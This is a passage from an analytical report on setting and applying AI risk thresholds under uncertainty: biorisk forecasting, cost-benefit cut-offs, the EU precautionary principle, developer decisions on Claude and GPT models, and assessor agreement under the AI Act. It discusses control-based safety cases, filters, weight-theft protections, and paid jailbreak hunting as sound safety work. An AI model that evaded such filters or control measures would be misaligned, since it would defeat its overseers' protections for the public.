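The trial was small, but the AI group's true success rate was very probably below 13 per cent, so the forecasts for it were clearly too high. The virologists had the most laboratory experience but made the worst forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other groups could be partly due to chance.

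Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the others succeeded, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate would rise to 1.3 per cent.

These estimates are more useful for setting a threshold than the forecasts about the virology test, because the trial measures uplift directly. But the size of the effect is still uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also converts uplift into risk, using historical cases, expert elicitation and comparisons with similar events. It concludes that if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also produced significant results in a study of a whole attack, the yearly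 risk of an epidemic from a lone terrorist might rise sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. In the hypothetical trial, a 20-point gain on easier tasks only about doubled the risk.

After learning the real results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their estimates also moved much closer together. In the first survey, the middle half had ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so some of this agreement may be conformity, as with the Delphi method.

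### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, but they have repeatedly underestimated its test scores. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results AI later achieved on four measures, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent to one of these results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

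The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The Institute treats this as a minimum for the 2026 result. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved 5, compared with the roughly 2 forecast for 2026. The forecast was badly wrong about the date, but the gap was only about three problems.

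In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had ended. That result alone accounted for about five-sixths of the increase expected by December.

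The same experts gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. In November, Astral Codex Ten listed a more recent miss. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving, by the end of the year, one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics.

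Forecasters disagree about what to learn from this. Some experts quoted by Astral Codex Ten regard it as one large error rather than many, because AI abilities tend to improve together, and they expect later forecasts to do better. Others think the usual method of starting from past rates of change works badly for AI. The first explanation is possible, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it when planning safeguards. Even if the panel's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a capability will arrive before the median date half the time. A developer that wants to be ready nine times out of ten should have its safeguards in place by the date at which the panel sees a 10 per cent chance that the capability has arrived, and earlier if it expects the panel to predict too late a date again.

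Correcting every forecast in the same direction would be wrong, though. Raising all forecasts of AI's effects because of the benchmark results would have made the forecasts for the laboratory trial even less accurate.

### Prediction markets and AI forecasters

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If the contract costs 12 cents, traders as a group give the event about a 12 per cent chance. Markets work poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a one-year contract on an epidemic trades at 1 cent, and a trader thinks the chance is only 0.3 per cent. The trader can pay 99 cents to bet against it and expect to gain 0.7 cents by the end of the year. A savings account would usually pay more, so the price may stay too high. Conditional markets are also limited because organisers must refund everyone if the condition is never met.

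AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, and their accuracy has improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people on ForecastBench, a set of questions drawn from data series and prediction platforms. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the Institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those.

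Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which isn't how they normally work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench reliably beat the price it was given. A system that copies a good market price will score well on ForecastBench, but it would have no price to copy for a new threat.

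In the summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. AI has therefore roughly caught up with good human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions.

Thresholds depend on conditional questions. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and they think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. They are also using a computer strategy game to test causal forecasts because, unlike with an epidemic, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

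### Forecasting harm to fundamental rights

None of these studies was designed to forecast harm to fundamental rights. Their questions are mostly about catastrophes, test scores and the economy. About half the questions in a survey on AI in 2025 were about real-world effects, but the examples in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* are cyberattacks, loss of control, revenue and public opinion.

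The methods would suit many of these harms better than epidemics, because wrongful decisions about benefits or jobs are common enough to count. A benefits agency could use the IDEA protocol to forecast wrongful decisions before launching a fraud screen, compare the forecasts with the results a year later, and learn which experts to trust next time. It could even use Cooke's model, with results from screens in other cities as seed questions.

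To do this, the agency would need questions that somebody can settle. It could ask, "What percentage of honest claimants born abroad will wrongly lose a payment within 12 months?" rather than "Will the screen discriminate?"

The agency would also have to decide in advance how to count the harm. In the earlier example, 1,470 honest people lost payments. If only one in seven of them appealed and won, a count of successful appeals would be 210, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted 1,470 would score very poorly. Independent reviewers could instead check a random sample of all stopped payments, including those nobody appealed.

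There is no obvious way to count some harms, such as humiliation or loss of privacy. Forecasters could instead predict what a panel will later conclude, much as the LEAP experts predict whether most of them will agree that general intelligence exists. The question can then be resolved, but the answer depends on who sits on the panel. Such questions are also easy to misread. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute had to revise its report after an error over how one was framed.

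The panel should include people who know how the harm happens, such as claimants, welfare advisers and interpreters. They may do badly on seed questions about false-positive rates, and Cooke's method could then give their answers little or no weight, even on matters they understand better than the statisticians do. The agency can avoid this by weighting experts separately for each kind of question, so that claimants' answers get more weight on missed deadlines than on error rates.

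## Deciding when the evidence is inconclusive

After running its tests, modelling the risk and asking experts, a developer will often still be unsure whether its model is dangerous. The developer has to decide whether to use extra safeguards anyway, because releasing the model without them is also a decision.

### Comparing the cost of safeguards with the loss they prevent

Suppose a loss L will happen with probability p, and safeguards costing C would prevent a share e of it. Without the safeguards, the expected loss is pL. With them, the expected loss falls by epL, so they are worth their cost if epL is more than C, or

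p > C ÷ (eL)

If the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent half of a $1 billion loss, they are worth applying when the probability of the loss is above 2 per cent. In the table, only the size of the loss changes.

| Loss | Safeguards are worth applying above |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.02% |

The company would need fairly good evidence of danger before spending the money if the possible loss were $100 million. But a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $100 billion is enough to justify the spending, so weak evidence can be sufficient.

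The probability in this formula is the chance of the loss, which is lower than the chance that the model has a dangerous capability. In the earlier example of a rule-out test, the chance that the model was dangerous was about 3.4 per cent if it failed and 50 per cent if it passed. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1-in-50 chance of causing the loss and a harmless one has none. The probability of the loss is then about 0.07 per cent after a fail and 1 per cent after a pass. If the loss would be $1 billion, the safeguards aren't worth their cost in either case. At $10 billion, they are worth it only after a pass. At $100 billion, they are worth it in both cases, so the company can apply them without waiting for the test.

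The test might still affect a more expensive decision. Suppose the company could prevent the whole $100 billion loss by withholding the model, at a cost of $500 million in revenue. Withholding costs $490 million more than the safeguards and prevents another $50 billion of losses, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.98 per cent. A pass puts the probability just above that threshold, so the company should then withhold the model. After a fail, it should release the model with safeguards.

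### Where the calculation fails

The company may not know the probability well enough to use the formula. In the second biorisk survey, for instance, the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent a year. If the company's experts disagreed that much and its cut-off was 0.2 per cent, some would favour the safeguards and others would oppose them. A wide range doesn't affect the decision when it falls entirely on one side of the cut-off, which is more likely when the loss is very large or the safeguards are very cheap.

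The formula also compares acting now with never acting, which is a mistake when a decision can't be reversed. Suppose a company could publish a model's weights, which it could never recall. Publishing would bring $20 million in benefits but carry a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss, so the expected gain is $10 million. Now suppose a further trial would show for certain whether the loss would occur, and waiting for it would cost $3 million. The company would then publish in 99 cases out of 100 and gain $16.8 million on average (0.99 × 20 − 3). Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing at once also has a positive expected gain.

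Finally, the company that pays for the safeguards may not suffer the loss. If a company would have to pay only 1 per cent of a $1 billion loss, safeguards that prevent half of that loss would save it at most $5 million. They cost $10 million, so a company that considered only its own money wouldn't buy them even if it were certain of the disaster. The fraud screen saves the benefits agency money, but honest claimants lose theirs. Adding up the gains and losses doesn't show whether the claimants should have to accept that.

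### The precautionary principle in EU law

In EU law, the precautionary principle applies to decisions made on inconclusive evidence. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when public authorities may use it. They must first identify a possible harmful effect and evaluate the available evidence as completely as they can. If the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk with enough certainty, they may act without waiting for proof of cause and effect. They may also do nothing, or only fund research or warn the public. The Commission calls this choice "eminently political" because it depends on how much risk a society will accept.

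The principle mainly covers the environment and the health of people, animals and plants, although EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, adds consumer policy. The principle therefore fits an AI-assisted epidemic better than a discriminatory CV tool.

The European Commission separates precaution by decision-makers from the prudence that scientists build into their estimates. This matters for AI because several people may each add a safety margin without telling the others. If, to be safe, an assessor doubles the estimate at each of five stages of an attack, the final risk estimate is 32 times too high. A manager who doesn't know this may add another margin. It is better for the assessor to report a best estimate and a range, so the manager can choose how cautious to be.

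#### The Pfizer judgment

The main court case is about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to add to chicken and pig feed in low doses to make the animals grow faster. Denmark banned this use in 1998 because it feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, which could make a group of related antibiotics useless in medicine.

According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition then found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said a full assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark sent a new study on live rats, but the committee replied that the study added nothing. The Council of the EU banned the antibiotic in every member state anyway. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the ban in case T-13/99.

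The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. It held that an authority doesn't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but can't rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on unverified conjecture. There must be some probability of harm, and the authority can't demand "zero risk", according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). An authority may depart from its scientific advisers' opinion, but Segnana explains that its reasons must be of at least the same scientific standard.

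In a parallel case, the court allowed the Council to ban a second antibiotic without asking the committee about it, because there was already enough evidence about similar antibiotics. By analogy, a regulator might be able to restrict a new AI model partly on the basis of tests of similar models.

Under Pfizer, a regulator probably couldn't restrict a model just because somebody could imagine a terrorist using it. The regulator would have a much better case if the model had corrected errors in dangerous laboratory protocols and experts had explained how a novice could use the corrections. But the court didn't say how probable a harm must be. It also reviewed only whether the institutions had made a manifest error, and declined to choose between the scientific views. Two authorities could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and the courts could uphold both.

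Pfizer also failed to get the ban suspended while the case continued. The judge held that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). When a case takes more than three years, the interim rule can matter as much to a company as the final judgment. It would matter even more for an AI model, which might be obsolete before the judgment.

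### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing can both cause harm. The strong form requires regulation of an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may stop a terrorist, but it may also slow down a vaccine researcher. If the strong principle forbids any step that might cause harm, it forbids both installing the filter and leaving it out.

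Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For instance, they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they worry more about a new danger than about missing out on a new cure. But he accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify an expensive response.

In the decision formula, the cost of the safeguards, C, includes the harm they cause. If a $10 million filter also delays medical research worth $30 million, C is $40 million, and the cut-off for a $1 billion loss rises from 2 to 8 per cent.

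The European Commission's version of the principle largely avoids the objection, because it requires authorities to compare the costs of acting with those of not acting. Measures must be proportionate, so an authority has to consider less restrictive ones that protect people equally well, and would need a good reason to ban a model if a filter would work as well. Measures must also be provisional, and authorities have to review them as the science develops.

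This is a good reply, but it makes the principle less distinctive. Once an authority has to weigh all the costs and benefits, it is doing something close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the principle, the authority still can't use a lack of proof as an excuse, and it must give public health more weight than economic interests. Provisional measures can also last a long time, because their duration depends on scientific progress rather than a deadline. If nobody pays for the research, a provisional filter could stay in place for years.

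### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1 per cent and the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.1 to 3 per cent. A developer that had to show its model was safe would fail, and so would an authority that had to show it was dangerous.

EU law uses both approaches. Companies must show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The European Commission allows an authority to shift the burden of proof to the producer as a precaution, but only case by case. The AI Act also splits the burden. Providers have to justify exemptions, which the Commission reads narrowly, while the Commission has to justify adding uses to the high-risk list.

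The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. If an authority has to prove danger, a developer has a reason not to look for it, because testing brings little benefit if it finds nothing and new duties if it finds something. If the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to test thoroughly. It also has the model, computers and staff needed for testing, which most authorities lack.

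The burden of proof for a leading model seems to belong with its developer rather than the public, because only the developer can fully examine it. Nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so the standard should be a stated level of confidence rather than proof. Developers of weaker models should have to provide less evidence, because a small company might be unable to afford more, even if its model is harmless.

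#### Safety cases

One way to put the burden on the developer is to require a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on one of three arguments: that the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions (alignment).

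Suppose a developer can't rule out that its model could help a novice make a weapon, so it makes a control argument. It claims that filters will block nearly all dangerous requests, that its staff will notice and fix any way round the filters before anyone can finish a weapon, and that no one can steal the model and run it without filters. It has to support each claim separately, for example by paying outsiders to attack the filters. If it is 95 per cent confident in each claim and the claims are independent, it should be only about 86 per cent (0.95^3) confident that all three are true.

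This is easier to check than a statement that the risks are acceptable, because a critic can say which claim is weak. But the developer chooses the claims and the evidence, so someone else needs the expertise and authority to reject the case. Few companies have arranged this, even internally. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they studied a score of zero for involving internal auditors.

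### How developers have acted on doubt

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to decide, without clear evidence either way, whether a model had crossed one of their own thresholds.

#### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never used before. The relevant threshold was the ability to help significantly with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model needed the protections but "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved less and was released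 under the old protections.

Anthropic added classifiers that check requests and answers as the model runs and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. It exempted some vetted organisations from these filters. It also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are reliable ways around the safeguards. To make the model's weights harder to steal, it required two people to authorise access to them and limited how fast data could leave its systems.

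Anthropic described applying the higher protections to Opus 4 as a precaution that its policy allowed. But *Activating ASL3 protections* also says the policy requires those protections if the company has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Read literally, the policy made the protections compulsory once Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed them. The company also said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

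#### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It was the first model OpenAI had put at this level for biological risk, according to *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. OpenAI said in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee said publicly that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

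OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, ran classifiers on it continuously, and sent suspicious requests to experts for review. An outside critique, *ChatGPT Agent*, points out that this was the first time OpenAI's claim of safety depended on its safeguards. In safety-case terms, the company had moved from an inability argument to a control argument.

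The same critique found that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI hadn't put those models at the High level, and the scores alone don't explain why it treated the agent differently. OpenAI may have thought that the agent's tools made it more dangerous in ways the tests missed, or the company may have become more cautious.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* uses almost the same sentence about "definitive evidence" to justify classifying GPT-5 as High too. OpenAI was therefore consistent from one release to the next, but the sentence doesn't indicate how strong the evidence was.

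#### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI first applied the High level to cyberattacks with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents this too as a precaution rather than a finding that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. The decision meant OpenAI needed cyber safeguards before release.

#### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. The pause fits the framework's rules for the Critical level.

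On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* attributes this decision to the model's ability to break into well-protected systems largely by itself. This time the company claimed that the model had the capability, not just that it might. It began releasing Astra two days later, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

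#### Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 level, for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, for novel ones. The judgement about CB-2 was more important than the one about CB-1, which probably had little practical effect because the company had been adding biological safeguards to its strongest models since Opus 4.

Anthropic had made the same judgement about a different model, Mythos 5, in June. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such groups are presumably the most likely to attempt a novel weapon, so another assessor could have taken the same evidence as a reason to treat CB-2 as possibly crossed.

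### Whether "cannot rule out" is a stable standard

A developer can never rule out a danger completely. Even 59 failed attempts at a task are consistent with a success rate of almost 5 per cent. The phrase "rule out" is therefore useful only if the developer says in advance what probability is low enough to ignore. Otherwise, two laboratories with the same evidence could both truthfully say that they couldn't rule out the danger, yet make different decisions.

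The standard is also easier to meet as models improve. A developer can rule out a danger quickly while its models fail easy tests, but once a model passes them, the developer needs slower and less conclusive tests. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Eventually, every leading model may count as possibly past the threshold. The threshold would then no longer distinguish between new models, but this isn't a serious problem if the safeguards are cheap and work well.

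The harder decisions then move to the next threshold, where the response costs more. Suppose the loss would be $100 billion and the safeguards would prevent half of it. If they cost $10 million, they are worth applying when the probability of the loss is above 0.02 per cent. If they cost $1 billion, because they delay a release or exclude most customers, the probability must be above 2 per cent. A developer can therefore be justified in demanding stronger evidence at a higher threshold. It can also do so because a competitor is about to release a similar model, and an outsider who sees only the decision can't tell which reason was decisive.

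The decisions of 2025 are weaker evidence of how developers behave under pressure than they seem. Anthropic had decided to prepare its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, so by the time of release it had already done much of the work and could act on weak evidence with little extra effort. The decision would have been a much tougher test if the protections had not been ready and the company had had to postpone the launch. OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra is better evidence, because it interrupted the development of the company's most capable model.

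Developers can also change the standard itself. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company could move from "we cannot rule it out" to "we have no definitive evidence" without changing a threshold. Since both statements can be true of the same model, the company could use the second as an excuse to leave out safeguards that the first would justify.

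To make such a change visible, a developer could publish, before testing a model, the probability at which it will act, the evidence it will use, and what it will do if the tests are inconclusive. It could still change its mind later, but it would have to explain why. It could follow the formula and set a higher probability for more expensive measures, provided it did so before it knew which model would be affected.

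## Getting different assessors to the same answer

To find out whether different assessors would reach the same decision from the same test results, somebody has to give several of them the same file and compare their answers. Publishing a decision rule before testing doesn't show this, though it does make it easier to see whether the developer later departs from the rule.

### Measuring agreement

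The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two assessors give the same answer. It can make assessors look more consistent than they are. Suppose two lawyers, A and B, classify the same 100 AI systems.

| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high-risk | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A: not high-risk | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 80 of the 100 systems. But each calls only 15 systems high-risk, so even if both had picked their 15 at random, they would agree on 74.5 per cent of systems on average (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85).

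Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The lawyers' kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ 0.255, or about 0.22. On a common scale, reproduced in *LAMUS* (2026), values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and those above 0.80 are "almost perfect". If each lawyer had called half the systems high-risk and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6.

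Two assessors can agree on most ratings and still have a low kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the AI models closest to a human's ratings matched 79 per cent of them, but kappa between the human and the models was never above 0.44. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports that two models agreed 97.58 per cent of the time but had a kappa of zero because the data were so unbalanced.

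Kappa can mislead in the other direction, because a handful of disagreements can push it close to zero when very few systems are high-risk. So it is best to publish the whole table. Of the 25 systems that at least one of the two lawyers calls high-risk, they agree on only 5. A company that sells one of the 25 would probably care more about that disagreement than about either summary figure.

### The noise audit

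In a noise audit, several people judge the same cases independently, and the organisers measure how much their answers differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their book *Noise* (2021). At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same customer to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent.

A market surveillance authority could run such an audit on CV tools. It might give ten assessors the same 50 files, including several tools close to the edge of the exemption for minor tasks. Each assessor would work alone and record an answer, the condition it rests on, and the reasons. If nine assessors call a tool exempt and one doesn't, 36 of the 45 pairs of assessors agree (80 per cent). If they split six to four, only 21 pairs agree (47 per cent).

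The pattern of disagreement helps the authority choose a remedy. If some assessors are stricter than their colleagues on almost every file, training could correct that. If assessors differ only on one kind of tool, the guidance on that tool is probably unclear. The authority can also check whether assessors are consistent over time by giving them a few of the same files months later, with the names changed.

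It helps to ask assessors for their intermediate steps as well as their conclusions, to see where they disagree. If two evaluators of a frontier model agree on the risk but only one would require safeguards, a clearer definition of the capability won't resolve their disagreement.

Assessors can agree and still be wrong, especially if they share a profession. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) acknowledges this about its own raters. Ten lawyers might all misunderstand what a ranking algorithm does, so the authority should include engineers and recruiters among its assessors.

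### Studies of classification under the AI Act

No published study appears to have run a full noise audit of risk classification under the Act. The best-known figure on uncertainty comes from *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. appliedAI sorted 106 systems used in ordinary company departments and found 19 high-risk (18 per cent), 44 low-risk, 1 possibly prohibited and 42 unclear (40 per cent). The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. Nine of the ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

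A few phrases caused most of the unclear cases. For example, appliedAI couldn't tell when software that assigns "tasks" to workers is merely making recommendations, or whether predictive maintenance software is a "safety component" of the machine it monitors. The study lists "Do different people agree with each other?" among the questions appliedAI wanted the EU institutions to consider, but appliedAI didn't measure agreement. The 40 per cent figure is out of date because it is based on drafts of the Act from 2021 and 2022, before legislators added the exemption for minor tasks and narrowed the definition of a safety component.

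*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a later study by the appliedAI Institute, used the final Act to classify 628 German start-ups by their riskiest product. Five AI models voted on each product, and two human reviewers then checked the result. They couldn't classify 69 start-ups (11 per cent), often because public descriptions left out how customers would use the product. They classified 142 of the other 559 as high-risk.

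The models' vote matched the final human answer for 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 89.6 per cent. Kappa, calculated from the published table of results, is about 0.84. In 49 of the 58 mismatches, the models classified the start-up as high-risk and the reviewers classified it as low-risk.

This is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. The reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. The study excluded the 69 unclear start-ups from the calculation and did not report how often the two reviewers disagreed with each other. It also ignored the exemption in Article 6(3), which involves much of the difficult judgement.

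*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a language model on prepared scenarios that specified each system's domain, data and intended use. The model did well on high-risk systems, with an F1 score of 0.85, which combines the share of its high-risk labels that were right with the share of high-risk systems it found. It was worse at distinguishing limited-risk systems, which have only transparency duties, from minimal-risk ones, and the answer could depend on the choice of keywords.

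*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a noise audit, but it concerns a different question, whether high-risk systems comply with the Act. An AI model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems. Three people with legal training, from a team of six, scored each excerpt for compliance from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two assessors and can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Marino and colleagues consider this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions. One excerpt, about credit scoring, received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

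Much of the disagreement came from two assessors, one generally harsh and the other lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. This is encouraging because differences in overall strictness are easier to correct than different readings of the law.

The best AI model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored within one point of the median expert on 113 of the 120 excerpts. But another model, o3 mini, scored 54 per cent of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and 2 per cent lower. If every provider used the same lenient model to check its documents, their assessments would be very consistent but often too favourable.

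### Agreement among evaluators of frontier models

Even less is known about how closely assessors agree on frontier models. Government AI safety institutes published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later one. The paper covers which institutes designed the tests and ran the models, but not how closely their results matched. Joint exercises would suit a noise audit, because the institutes could test the same model separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them.

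Ratings of company safety policies can differ widely when their scope differs. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5 per cent and DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written frameworks, but AI Lab Watch also considered other evidence of safety work, so the two could agree on every fact and still rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues also revised their scores until few disagreements remained within the team. This probably improved the scores, but a noise audit would need each assessor's scores from before the revisions.

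Evaluators seem to agree fairly well on what a test is about. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), an AI model sorted test questions by the capabilities and behavioural tendencies listed for the EU Code of Practice. Its agreement with experts, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. It is much harder to agree on whether the results show that a model is dangerous, as the conflicting views on Anthropic's twofold criterion illustrate.

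### Examples, decision trees and precedents

Worked examples make the wording of a trigger more precise. The European Commission included them in its draft guidelines partly to help people apply Article 6 more uniformly, and it may update them over time. The most useful examples come in pairs that differ in a single fact, so that an assessor can see which fact matters. For instance, the appliedAI Institute suggests that shift-planning software may be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers, but could become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Examples don't help much with a product that resembles two of them equally.

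A decision tree makes assessors ask the same questions in the same order. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) tested one, built as a web tool, with 78 employees of a large industrial company. The tool asks whether the EU AI Act applies, whether the system's use is prohibited, whether it falls under the product route or the Annex III list, and whether it meets an exemption condition or profiles people. Users opened definitions and examples more often than any other kind of help. Of the 67 who used the final version on their own, 21 had difficulty with at least one question. Nine of them named the question about whether another EU law required an outside check of their product.

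Each participant classified a different system, so the study doesn't show whether the tree makes people agree. Every extra question is another chance to disagree. If two assessors have an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each of five questions, they will agree on all five only 77 per cent of the time, although some differences won't change the final class. A badly worded question can also lead many people to the same mistake. When Schnitzer and colleagues watched people use an early version, several answered the question on prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, when they should have considered its intended use.

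Precedents let assessors follow an earlier decision on a similar case. A court judgment can settle what a phrase means, but judgments take years. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* is a public, unofficial collection meant to help providers and authorities align their views. The institute reported that it held 641 systems in September 2024, including the 106 from the 2023 study. But the institute warns that its classifications don't take the Article 6(3) exemption into account, so a company that copied an entry today might get the law wrong. Whoever maintains a collection of precedents therefore needs to date the entries and mark those that no longer apply.

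### Shared tests and outside evaluators

Assessors who collect different evidence can reach different answers even when the wording is clear. Shared tests can fix this if, besides the questions, they specify the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools, and whether a refusal counts as a failure. Two laboratories that follow the same instructions on the same model should then get results that differ only by chance.

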